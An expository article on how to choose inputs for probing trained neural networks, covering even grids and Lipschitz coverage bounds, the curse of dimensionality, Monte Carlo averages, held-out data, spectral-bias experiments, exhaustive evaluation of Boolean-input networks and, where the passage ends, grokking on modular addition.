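# Choosing inputs to probe a neural network: even grids in low dimensions, held-out data in high dimensions

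## A network as a function, and the choice of where to evaluate it

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear step. The multipliers and offsets are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, usually over many passes through a collection of examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The parameters then stay fixed, so the same input always yields the same output, and the trained network is a function f that assigns an output f(x) to every input x. A digit classifier, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel in a picture and returns a score for each digit. Even a language model that picks its words at random computes a fixed function, from a text to the probabilities of the next word.

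Researchers can study such a function by inspecting the parameters, or by feeding in inputs and recording the outputs. Inspecting the parameters alone can mislead, because networks with very different parameters can compute similar functions. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, trained an image classifier three times from different random starting parameters, on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs. The three sets of parameters began far apart and moved further apart. But the three networks' outputs on a batch of validation images began almost the same and changed in largely the same way through early training, separating only later.

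A probe set consists of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) that a trained network f produces on them. To build one, an investigator chooses the input domain (the set of all inputs under consideration), how much weight to give each part of the domain, and the number of points n.

The choice of domain can change the answer even in a toy case. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, work through a network with two inputs whose first layer adds them and replaces any negative sum with zero. If each input is a whole number from −3 to 3, all equally likely, the layer outputs zero with probability 4/7, because 28 of the 49 pairs have a sum of zero or less. If each input can instead be any real number in the same range, the probability is 1/2, because a sum of exactly zero now has probability zero.

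A summary of the outputs, such as an average or a histogram, depends on how the inputs are weighted. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, give every possible image the same weight because they want to count how many inputs lead to each output value. Benjamin and colleagues instead weight inputs by the data distribution, the probability distribution from which the training and test examples came. Zhang and Wiklicky combine the two approaches for 28×28 images, using a coarse grid of inputs but taking the weights from the training set.

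Most probe sets come from one of three procedures. An even grid places points at equal spacing along every input variable, so m points per variable give m^d points for d variables. Uniform sampling draws inputs at random, with every input in the domain equally likely. Data-distributed sampling draws them from the data distribution. An even grid and uniform sampling both give every part of the domain the same density of points on average, but uniform sampling leaves some larger gaps. A hundred grid points on the interval from 0 to 1 are 0.01 apart, while the largest gap among a hundred random points averages about 0.05.

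### The cost of coverage

A probe set has coverage if every point of the domain lies within a stated distance of some probed point. Coverage lets an investigator infer outputs at inputs nobody has tried, provided that f cannot change too fast. Let each of the d inputs run from 0 to 1, and suppose that for any two inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest rate at which its output can change. Distance here means the largest change in any single coordinate.

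Now cut the domain into cubes of side h and evaluate f at the centre of each. No point of a cube differs from the centre by more than h/2 in any coordinate, so the output at the centre is wrong by at most Lh/2 anywhere in the cube. To stay within a tolerance ε the investigator sets h = 2ε/L. That makes L/(2ε) cubes along each axis, and

N = (L / 2ε)^d

cubes altogether.

Suppose L = 10 and ε = 0.05. The output could then rise from 0 to 1 over a tenth of the input range, and the investigator wants to know it everywhere to within 0.05. With one input, this takes 100 evaluations, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. With five inputs, it takes 100^5 = 10^10 evaluations, which is heavy but possible for a small network. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28×28 image, it takes 10^1568.

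No arrangement of points can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer probes than the grid. Suppose some point z lies further than ε/L from every probe. The function equal to L times the distance to the nearest probe and the negative of that function both obey the limit L and are zero at every probe, but they differ by more than 2ε at z. No reconstruction from the recorded outputs can be within ε of both. Every point must therefore lie within ε/L of a probe, so cubes of side 2ε/L centred on the probes must fill the domain. Each cube has volume (2ε/L)^d, so filling a domain of volume 1 takes at least (L/2ε)^d probes, which is the number in the grid.

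Krieg and Ullrich (2026) call such constructions fooling functions in *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of how many evaluations it takes to recover an unknown function. They use them to show that equally spaced points are optimal for one input, with a worst-case error of 1/(2n) for n points when L = 1. Choosing each point based on earlier outputs does not help in this setting, because a fooling function outputs zero at every probe. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) states the result for domains of other shapes, where the minimum number of queries equals the covering number. This is the smallest number of points needed so that everywhere in the domain is within the required distance of one of them.

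The same bound also shows how much accuracy a fixed number of evaluations can guarantee. For a network with six inputs, 10^12 evaluations are enough to meet the tolerance above. With 784 inputs, they cannot guarantee a worst-case error below 4.83, while a single evaluation at the centre of the domain already guarantees 5. Neither guarantee is useful for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, because guessing 0.5 everywhere, without any evaluations, is never wrong by more than 0.5.

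A grid needs even more points when distance is measured in a straight line. LORIA's *The curse of dimensionality*, a teaching page from a French computer-science laboratory, does the calculation for this case, where the corner of a cube of side h lies h√d/2 from its centre. For 784 inputs, √d is 28, so a grid needs 28 times as many points along every axis, and the total rises from 10^1568 to about 10^2703 for the same values of L and ε.

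Assuming that f is smooth does not help much either. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*, define the curse of dimensionality as exponential growth, in the number of inputs, of the evaluations needed for a given accuracy. They proved that it persists for functions with any fixed number of bounded derivatives. Krieg and Ullrich report that even for functions with derivatives of every order, all bounded by 1, recovering the function everywhere to within any error below 1 takes at least 2^(d/2) evaluations when d is even, or about 10^118 for 784 inputs.

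These are all worst-case results for an investigator who knows only a general limit on f and a list of outputs, and who wants a guarantee for every function that fits. A trained network is a single function, and quite an unusual one. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same point about network size. Approximating every function with L = 1 on 784 inputs would take on the order of ε^−784 parameters, more than any conceivable machine could store, so it is puzzling that real networks of ordinary size perform adequately. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that the functions people want from networks are an exponentially small and highly structured subset of all functions. Someone who knew that structure or could read the parameters might need far fewer evaluations, but recorded outputs and a Lipschitz constant do not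 provide that knowledge.

There are finitely many digital images of a given size, but too many to evaluate a network on all of them. An 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 brightness levels, so there are 256^784 distinct 28×28 greyscale images, or about 10^1888. A 32×32 colour image has three values per pixel, 3,072 in all, which makes 256^3072 images, or about 10^7398. For comparison, Lin and colleagues put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^78.

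| Inputs to the network | Grid points for L = 10, ε = 0.05 | Distinct inputs at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 256 |
| 5 | 10^10 | about 10^12 |
| 784 (28×28 greyscale) | 10^1568 | about 10^1888 |
| 3,072 (32×32 colour) | 10^6144 | about 10^7398 |

Even a coarse grid, with only two brightness levels per pixel, contains 2^784 images of 28×28 pixels, about 10^236, and the error bound at that spacing is Lh/2 = 2.5.

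### Averages do not require coverage

Many questions about a network concern an average and not its output at every point. How often does the classifier return a score above 0.9? How far apart, on average, are the outputs of two networks? To answer such a question the investigator fixes a distribution over inputs, draws n of them independently, and averages the quantity of interest g over the draws. If g has standard deviation σ under that distribution, the sum of n independent values has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error of the average, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is therefore

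σ / √n.

The number of inputs, d, does not appear in this formula. If g is 1 when the score exceeds 0.9 and 0 otherwise, then σ is at most 0.5, and 10,000 draws estimate the proportion of scores above 0.9 with a standard error of at most 0.005, whether the network has one input or a million.

This method of estimating by random draws is called the Monte Carlo method, and it depends on the randomness. Krieg and Ullrich prove that with points fixed in advance, estimating even the average is subject to the curse of dimensionality. For L = 10, an error of 0.05 and 784 inputs, their lower bound is 25^784 points, or about 10^1096, if the error limit is to hold for every function in the class. A hundred random draws give a standard error of at most 0.05 whenever the outputs lie between 0 and 1. The fixed rule needs far more points because it has to be accurate for every function, whereas the random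 estimate only has to be close most of the time, and an unlucky draw can be further off.

Benjamin and colleagues measured the distance between two networks as the average difference between their outputs on the same inputs. They acknowledged that estimating this distance might take prohibitively many examples. For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 input values, they found that a few hundred images generally brought the estimate to within a few percent. Distances from the starting network early in training varied more from image to image, relative to their size, and needed more examples.

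An average gives much less information than the function itself, though. If a network misbehaves inside a cube half as wide as the domain along every axis, that region is half the domain when there is one input. With 784 inputs it is 2^−784 of the domain, about 10^−236, and uniform sampling will in practice never land in it. The estimated average will still be excellent, because the region contributes almost nothing to the true average, but the investigator will learn nothing about what happens there. According to Krieg and Ullrich, randomised methods, like deterministic ones, need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with dimension to recover a function everywhere, even when the function has derivatives of every order.

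In high dimensions, it is therefore impractical to map the whole function, but estimating averages still takes little computation. The investigator must still choose which inputs to average over, and this choice matters greatly for images.

### What a uniformly drawn image looks like

Uniform sampling seems impartial because it makes every possible image equally likely, but almost every image it produces looks the same mid-grey from a distance. Each pixel's brightness is chosen independently from the whole numbers 0 to 255, with a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation σ of about 73.9. The average brightness of n pixels has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which for a 784-pixel image is 73.9/28, or about 2.6. Fewer than one image in a million has an average brightness outside the range from 114 to 141.

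A white-on-black handwritten digit with a fifth of its pixels fully lit and the rest dark has an average brightness of 51, about 29 standard deviations below the mean for uniform random images. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent values falls far from its mean, the chance that a uniform draw is this dark is less than 10^−61.

Uniform draws differ from photographs in more than overall brightness, since a photograph of a face can also average 127.5. They lack any relation between neighbouring pixels. The chance that all hundred pixels in a 10×10 corner fall in the bottom tenth of the range, and so look like dark background, is about 10^−99. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are often similar. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) describes one well-known form of this relation: when a Fourier transform splits a natural image into patterns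 of different fineness, the strength of the patterns follows a power law. Images made of independent pixels have, on average, equal strength at every scale.

Images with uniformly random pixels look like plain static, as *Recomposed realities* (2025) shows by printing four of them beside four photographs. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* notes that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Noise fills most of the rest.

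Averaging a classifier's output over 10,000 uniformly drawn images will therefore estimate its average over all possible images quite accurately, but the result will describe its behaviour on static. This is the right figure for some purposes. Liu and colleagues want the complete output distribution, which counts how many inputs in the domain, including noise, lead to each output value. They still consider plain uniform sampling impractically slow, because it almost never reaches the rare inputs that produce unusual outputs. But even a very large uniform sample reveals almost nothing about how the classifier treats digits.

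### Held-out data

The usual alternative is to draw inputs from the data distribution, most often by using held-out data, which are collected examples that the developers did not use to train or select the network. The standard error σ/√n assumes that the draws are independent of the function under study. Training examples break that assumption because training adjusts f to give the desired outputs on them. A network can reproduce every training label and still do poorly on new pictures. In the experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, all three networks fitted their 5,000 training images perfectly but classified only about half of the test images correctly.

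*Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (2019) objects to using collected data to describe a network. It argues that an outsider may not know which data the network was trained on, and that a limited collection of examples can never characterise the input space accurately. It instead generates synthetic inputs that excite a chosen neuron. The objection is correct about coverage, and the counts above show that collecting more pictures could not realistically solve the problem. The objection matters less when the goal is to estimate an average over the data distribution, for which a few hundred or a few thousand independent examples may be enough.

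Beyond that average, researchers usually want conclusions about the inputs of interest, generally those they expect the network to receive in use, and they treat the held-out set as a representative sample of those inputs. The formula σ/√n does not justify this assumption, which needs to be examined separately.

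## One input: a regression network evaluated on an even grid

When a network has only one input, an even grid is cheap enough to record its whole curve many times during training. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, did this to find out which parts of a target curve a network learns first. Their target was a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1:

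λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ).

The frequency kᵢ is the number of cycles a wave completes across the interval, the amplitude Aᵢ is the height of its peaks, and the phase φᵢ shifts it sideways. The frequencies were the multiples of 5 from 5 to 50, and the phases were random.

The network had six layers of 256 rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Rahaman and colleagues trained the network to reproduce λ at 200 equally spaced points, using all 200 in each of 80,000 training steps. Every 100 steps, they evaluated it on the same 200 points and measured the strength of each of the ten frequencies in its output. They therefore evaluated the network on the full grid 800 times in one run, which produced 160,000 outputs.

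They divided each strength by the amplitude of the same wave in the target, so a value of 1 means the network has fully learned that wave. On average over ten runs with different phases, the low frequencies reached their targets first. The waves had equal amplitudes and contributed equally to the training error, so amplitude cannot explain this order. The researchers then made the amplitudes increase with frequency in equal steps, from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The highest-frequency wave contributed 100 times as much to the mean squared error as the lowest-frequency wave, and the network still learned the low frequencies first.

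Rahaman and colleagues call this tendency spectral bias. Xu, Zhang and Xiao found it independently and named it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018).

In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues shifted all the parameters of a trained network by a set distance in 100 random directions and measured the spectrum again. Much smaller shifts were enough to weaken the high frequencies than the low ones, which suggests that the high frequencies depend on many parameters being finely tuned to each other.

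### Reading frequencies from evenly spaced outputs

The strengths come from the discrete Fourier transform. For outputs f(x₀), …, f(xₙ₋₁) at the points xⱼ = j/n, its coefficient at frequency k is

F(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) e^(−2πi·jk/n),

where i is the square root of −1 and e^(−iθ) is shorthand for cos θ − i sin θ. In other words, the formula multiplies the outputs by a cosine and a sine of frequency k and averages the products. The average is large if the outputs rise and fall in step with either wave. Using both makes the size of F(k) independent of the phase.

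Even spacing keeps the frequencies apart. Suppose the output contains a wave e^(2πi·lx) of frequency l. (A sine is a combination of two of these, with frequencies l and −l.) Its contribution to F(k) is

(1/n) Σⱼ e^(2πi·j(l−k)/n).

Each term in the sum is a point on the circle of radius 1 around zero. If l = k, every term is 1, so the average is 1. If l − k is a whole number but not a multiple of n, the terms are evenly spaced around the circle, so their average is 0. The waves at frequencies 5 and 15 therefore contribute nothing to the coefficient at frequency 10.

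On unevenly spaced points, the terms no longer cancel, so each wave affects the coefficients of the others. With 200 random points and the ten equal waves of this experiment, this error would typically be about 30% of each coefficient. The simple average above therefore works only on an even grid, but an investigator with uneven points could fit all the waves jointly by least squares.

### What 200 points cannot show

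The same sum also equals 1 when l − k is 200, 400 or any other multiple of n, so the transform cannot separate those frequencies. For a sine of frequency 195, the value at the point j/200 is

sin(2π·195·j/200) = sin(2πj − 2π·5·j/200) = −sin(2π·5·j/200).

At all 200 points, it equals a sine of frequency 5 with its sign flipped. A sine of frequency 205 matches the frequency-5 wave without the flip. This effect is called aliasing. On this grid, waves are distinguishable only below the Nyquist frequency, which is 100, half the number of points per unit of input.

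The arithmetic assumes points at 0, 0.005 and so on up to 0.995. Rahaman and colleagues say only that their points are uniformly spaced in [0, 1]. If the grid includes both ends, the spacing is 1/199 and the wave that mimics frequency 5 has frequency 194.

A sine of frequency 200 is zero at every point of the grid, so adding it to the network's output at any amplitude would change neither the recorded values nor the training error. The sine plays the same role as the fooling functions of the previous section.

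Refining the grid can reveal such hidden waves. Adding the 200 midpoints gives a spacing of 1/400 and raises the limit to frequency 200. At every midpoint, a sine of frequency 195 has the opposite sign to the flipped frequency-5 wave that it matched on the coarse grid, so the finer grid distinguishes the two. If the coefficients below 100 stay the same on the finer grid and those between 100 and 200 are close to zero, the coarse grid was probably adequate. The check is not proof, because on 400 points a sine of frequency 395 still matches a flipped sine of frequency 5.

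A limit on the slope of the curve closes this gap. With equal amplitudes, the target's slope cannot exceed 2π(5 + 10 + … + 50), or about 1,728. If the trained network's slope stays within the same limit, the formula N = L/(2ε) from the previous section shows that 17,280 evaluations are enough to determine its output everywhere on the interval to within 0.05. That is about a tenth of the evaluations one training run already used for monitoring. The network's slope may be larger than the target's, but Rahaman and colleagues derive an upper bound from its parameters by multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. This bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, so using it may require far more points than the curve needs.

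The probe grid should also be finer than the training grid, because the training error does not measure the network's output between training points. Xu, Zhang and Xiao trained networks on 600 evenly spaced points of a staircase function on [−1, 1] and evaluated them on 1,200. A network that started from small random parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, followed the staircase on both grids. One that started with a standard deviation of 10 also fitted the 600 training points well, but its output fluctuated strongly on the finer grid. They argue that these fluctuations were present before training and remained because the training points could not constrain frequencies above the highest one the training grid could resolve.

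Rahaman and colleagues probed their network on its training grid, so their spectrum shows how quickly the network matched each wave at the training points, but not what it did between them. The order they found is still credible, because all ten waves lie well below the limit of 100. The researchers also prove that the frequency components of a ReLU network with one input shrink in proportion to 1/k² when k is large. This makes a strong hidden wave at frequency 195 unlikely in a network with moderate weights, though the argument is based on the network's form rather than its recorded outputs.

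Knowing the network's output at every point in [0, 1] would not determine its output outside that interval. Adding the term c·max(0, x − 1) to the network changes nothing on [0, 1] but shifts the output at x = 2 by c, which can be any number. A ReLU network with one more unit in each layer can include this term. The Fourier coefficients don't determine the outputs outside the interval either, because the waves they describe repeat with period 1 and would give x = 1.3 the same value as x = 0.3. A one-input ReLU network is made of finitely many straight segments, so far enough from the interval its output follows a straight line while the target keeps oscillating.

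### Explanations and exceptions

Networks learn low frequencies first in many other experiments too, though not in all. A common explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), training removes error patterns with large eigenvalues under this kernel quickly and those with small eigenvalues slowly. For some architectures, low frequencies have the large eigenvalues.

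A network can take much longer to learn high frequencies than low ones. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives the exact error of a simple network on [0, 1] and finds that the highest frequency it has learned grows as the fourth root of the number of iterations, so learning a frequency ten times as high takes 10,000 times as many iterations. A grid that is too coarse, or training that stops early, can easily hide the high frequencies the network has not learned. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the high-frequency error often remains noticeable after the overall training error has levelled off.

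In several recent results, the bias toward learning low frequencies first depends on the network and data. In a one-input example from *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), the input first passes through a layer of random waves. If their frequencies centre on zero, the network learns low frequencies first, but if they centre on another value, it learns frequencies near that value before the low ones. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews networks that learn a flexible curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It cites experiments in which these networks captured high-frequency signals within a few iterations, though very fine curves can make them more sensitive to noise.

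The role of the training algorithm is less clear. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes spectral bias to optimisers that use the slope of the training error but not its curvature, and proposes a curvature-based optimiser that reduces the bias. But Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, report that the bias also appears under quasi-Newton methods, which estimate curvature. Using curvature may therefore reduce the bias, but it does not reliably remove it.

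Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, calls the principle "a tendency rather than a rule" for ReLU networks whose inputs lie on a sphere. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Zhai compares how fast the error in each component changes in absolute terms, so the error in a high-frequency component can change faster just because more of it remains, whereas Rahaman and colleagues measured the fraction of each wave that the network had learned. Zhai's formula for the components of a single ReLU unit is also wrong, because it gives a positive value at degree 3, where the integral it is meant to evaluate is zero. The exponential decay that Zhai derives from the formula is therefore unreliable.

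Wang and Gu (2026) give a firmer result in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* for models that add up fixed functions and train only the multipliers. At each frequency, the strength with which training directly corrects the error is the product of capacity, which is the share of that wave the fixed functions can represent, and the average speed at which the model learns that share. A weak high-frequency coefficient during training may therefore mean that the model is learning the frequency slowly or that it cannot fully represent it, and one snapshot of the outputs cannot distinguish the two. Wang and Gu prove that the lower of two frequencies converges faster under certain conditions, but they stress that this is not always the case.

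### From a grid to images

Even with only two inputs, a network's behaviour on the data may not show how it behaves over the whole domain. Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points along a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with L petals, and defined the target as a wave along the curve. With L = 20 and a wave of frequency 200, they trained two networks with the same architecture, but different random starting parameters, to predict whether the wave was high or low. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve, but their predictions differed widely over the rest of the plane.

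When the target was a sum of waves with frequencies from 20 to 200, the networks also learned the high frequencies more easily on flower-shaped curves with more petals. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding path through it. A frequency measured along the data therefore depends on both the network and the data.

For images, the direct method is out of reach. Rahaman and colleagues call explicit evaluation of the Fourier coefficients prohibitively expensive on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the number of grid points in the previous section's table shows why. They looked for the bias indirectly instead. They took MNIST images of two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and added a wave to the labels, so that the training target became

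τ(x) = τ₀(x) + β sin(k‖x‖).

Here τ₀ is the correct label, β sets the strength of the added noise, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the image's squared pixel values. If the network learns low frequencies first, low-frequency noise should corrupt its outputs from the start of training, and high-frequency noise only later.

They tested this on separate images with correct labels. Slow noise reduced the network's accuracy. With fast noise, the error on the separate images fell early in training and then rose, and its lowest value depended little on the strength of the noise. These frequencies are low compared with those in the one-input experiment. At k = 0.5, one of the higher values, the wave completes just over two cycles between an all-black image, with length 0, and an all-white one, with length 28.

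For a more direct view, Rahaman and colleagues replaced sine waves with patterns derived from the images themselves. They calculated a similarity between every pair of images, which falls as the distance between them grows, and arranged the results in a matrix. The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of this matrix each assign one number to every image. The coefficient of the network's output on the nth pattern is

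f̃[n] = Σⱼ f(xⱼ) vₙ(xⱼ).

On 50 evenly spaced points in [0, 1], the eigenvectors resemble sine waves of increasing frequency, which is why n is used as a stand-in for frequency on images. The network matched the correct labels after about 200 training steps and only later fitted the added high-n noise. The sum includes only points in the dataset, and in this experiment even the check against correct labels used the training images.

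Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, object that adding noise contaminates the labels, and that Rahaman and colleagues tested only one fairly shallow type of network. They developed two methods that work with the original labels.

Their projection method reduces each image to a single number. Xu (2018), in *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions*, describes the steps. He subtracts the average image, finds the direction p in which the images vary most (the first principal component), projects every image onto p, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. The network still receives the full images. Only the Fourier formula uses the projections:

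ŷ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ e^(−2πi·k(p·xⱼ)).

Here yⱼ is one entry of the label for image xⱼ. Replacing yⱼ with the network's output hⱼ in the same formula gives ĥ(k), and the relative error at frequency k is |ĥ(k) − ŷ(k)| / |ŷ(k)|. Xu and colleagues tracked this error for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and in both it fell first at low frequencies. They report similar results for other output entries and directions.

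The projections are unevenly spaced, so frequencies leak into one another as they would on a random set of points. Xu and colleagues compared only selected prominent frequencies, where leakage matters less. A more basic limitation is that two very different images can have the same projection. If the network's output is 0.5 too high on one and 0.5 too low on the other, the errors cancel at every frequency k, so the projection method does not detect them.

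The filtering method covers all directions at once. It replaces each label with a weighted average over the dataset, giving nearby images more weight:

yⱼ(low) = Σₘ yₘ G(xⱼ − xₘ) / Σₘ G(xⱼ − xₘ), with G(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2δ).

The low-frequency part is this smoothed label, and the high-frequency part is the remainder, yⱼ − yⱼ(low). A larger δ averages over a wider neighbourhood and leaves only slower variation in the low part. Applying the same split to the network's outputs gives a relative error for each part:

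e(low) = √( Σⱼ |yⱼ(low) − hⱼ(low)|² / Σⱼ |yⱼ(low)|² ),

and likewise for e(high). Xu and colleagues regard the frequency principle as false for a network if e(low) does not stay below e(high) across different values of δ. They tested a fully connected network on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 a small convolutional network and VGG16, a much larger image classifier. In every case, the low-frequency error fell much faster.

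This result covers far larger networks than the one-input experiment did, but it supports a narrower conclusion about each. On [0, 1], a fine enough grid can support a conclusion about the network's function on its whole domain. On images, the conclusion covers only the function's values at the data points, either along one direction or averaged over all directions. Because neither formula uses outputs between the images, two networks that agree on the dataset and differ everywhere else, like the pair trained on the flower, would have identical spectra under both methods. Refining the grid could distinguish such networks on [0, 1], but it would take too much computation for images.

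Xu and colleagues argue that aliasing is nevertheless harmless for ordinary image datasets. Along the directions they examined, the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 vary mostly at low frequencies, and the spectrum of the training set closely matches that of the training and test sets combined. Their evidence covers the images in those datasets, which is enough if those images are the inputs of interest.

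They also give a case where a sample of the inputs badly misrepresents the function. The parity function takes d inputs, each −1 or 1, and returns their product, so flipping any one input flips the output. It varies only at high frequencies. With d = 10, Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 randomly chosen inputs. The spectrum of that sample contained low frequencies that the full function lacks, just as 200 grid points turn a sine of frequency 195 into one of frequency 5. The network fitted these false low frequencies, and its outputs over the whole domain had the wrong strength at almost every frequency. Xu and colleagues could see this because the domain has only 2^10 = 1,024 inputs, few enough to evaluate the network on every one.

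## Small finite input spaces: every input evaluated

When a domain is small enough to evaluate in full, as it was for the parity function, no inputs lie between the probes, so an investigator does not need a Lipschitz constant. There is also no sampling error, and the same recorded outputs give the exact average under any weighting of the inputs.

### Seven Boolean inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used such a domain to find out which functions a network tends to compute before any training. Their network took seven Boolean inputs, each 0 or 1, passed them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and returned a single 0 or 1. Seven Boolean inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations. Listing the outputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits, and on this domain the string is the function.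 Two networks with the same string compute the same function, however much their parameters differ. (The network would also accept an input of 0.5, and the two might disagree there, but 0.5 is not in the domain.)

Listing all the inputs is much easier than listing all the functions. There are 2^128 possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network could express almost all of them. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) goes through all 2^32 Boolean functions of five inputs, or about 4.3 billion. It reports that the 2^64 functions of six inputs are too many to go through.

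Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore sampled the functions. They drew the network's parameters at random, from Gaussian distributions or uniformly from a fixed range, evaluated all 128 inputs, and counted how often each string came up. Most of their samples contained 10^7 networks and the largest contained 10^10, which makes 1.28 trillion evaluations. If all functions were equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs among 10^10 draws would be about 10^−19, so even one repeat would be strong evidence of a bias. In fact the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. The probability of the rth most common function was close to

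P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r),

a pattern known as Zipf's law. The choice of parameter distribution made little difference.

The formula has no adjustable parameters and gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend it to all 2^128 functions and estimate that the functions' probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because a sample of 10^10 networks only reaches probabilities down to about 10^−10. By the same formula, that covers roughly the hundred million most common functions.

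To measure how simple a function is, they used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing text. The method reads the string from one end and cuts it into words, each of them the shortest piece that does not already occur earlier in the string. For a string of n bits that are not all the same,

K = log₂(n) · [N(forwards) + N(backwards)] / 2,

where N is the number of words when reading in each direction. With 128 bits, log₂(n) is 7. A constant string has complexity 7 by definition. A network that copies its last input produces 0101…01, which splits into three words in either direction and so has complexity 21.

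The value depends on the order of the inputs. If they were listed in a scrambled order, the network that copies its last input would produce an irregular string with a higher complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues listed the inputs in numerical order and argue that any simple ordering has a negligible effect. They found the same pattern with other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula they could find for the function and the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input.

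All the high-probability functions had low complexity. This matches an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function f. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out functions that occurred only once, because a function seen once in 10^8 draws may have a true probability far below 10^−8.

The bound only implies that if a network strongly favours some functions, they will be simple ones. It does not explain why there is a bias at all, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They proved that a bias exists for a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number t of inputs on which a seven-input perceptron outputs 1 is equally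 likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127. This is because, for any fixed sizes of the weights, there are 128 equally likely patterns of signs, and each gives a different t. Only one function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, and they share a probability of 1/128. A perceptron can compute many more functions with t near 64, so each of those is, on average, much less likely.

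### Does the bias explain learning?

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used the same 128 inputs to test whether the bias in random networks affects what trained networks do on new inputs. They replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function, because with tanh a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. The test error is exact because those 64 are all the remaining inputs.

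About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The network with the weaker bias made considerably more errors than the one with the stronger bias when the target function was simple, though both did poorly when it was very complex. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the complex ones together still outweighed the simple ones.

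Researchers still dispute how far the bias in random parameters explains which functions training finds. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how often two training methods found each function, and compared this with the function's probability among random networks that fit the training data. The two estimates agreed closely, with some scatter. However, plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which trains on small random batches of examples, failed to fit the training data in this task, so they used variants of it. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with random sampling on image classifiers trained on 30, 300 and 600 examples. Gradient descent generalised better with little data, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

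### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues also evaluated a network on every input, but they wanted to know how it produced its answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs.

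The network was trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. The training and test pairs together include every possible input, so there are no untested inputs on which the finished network could fail.

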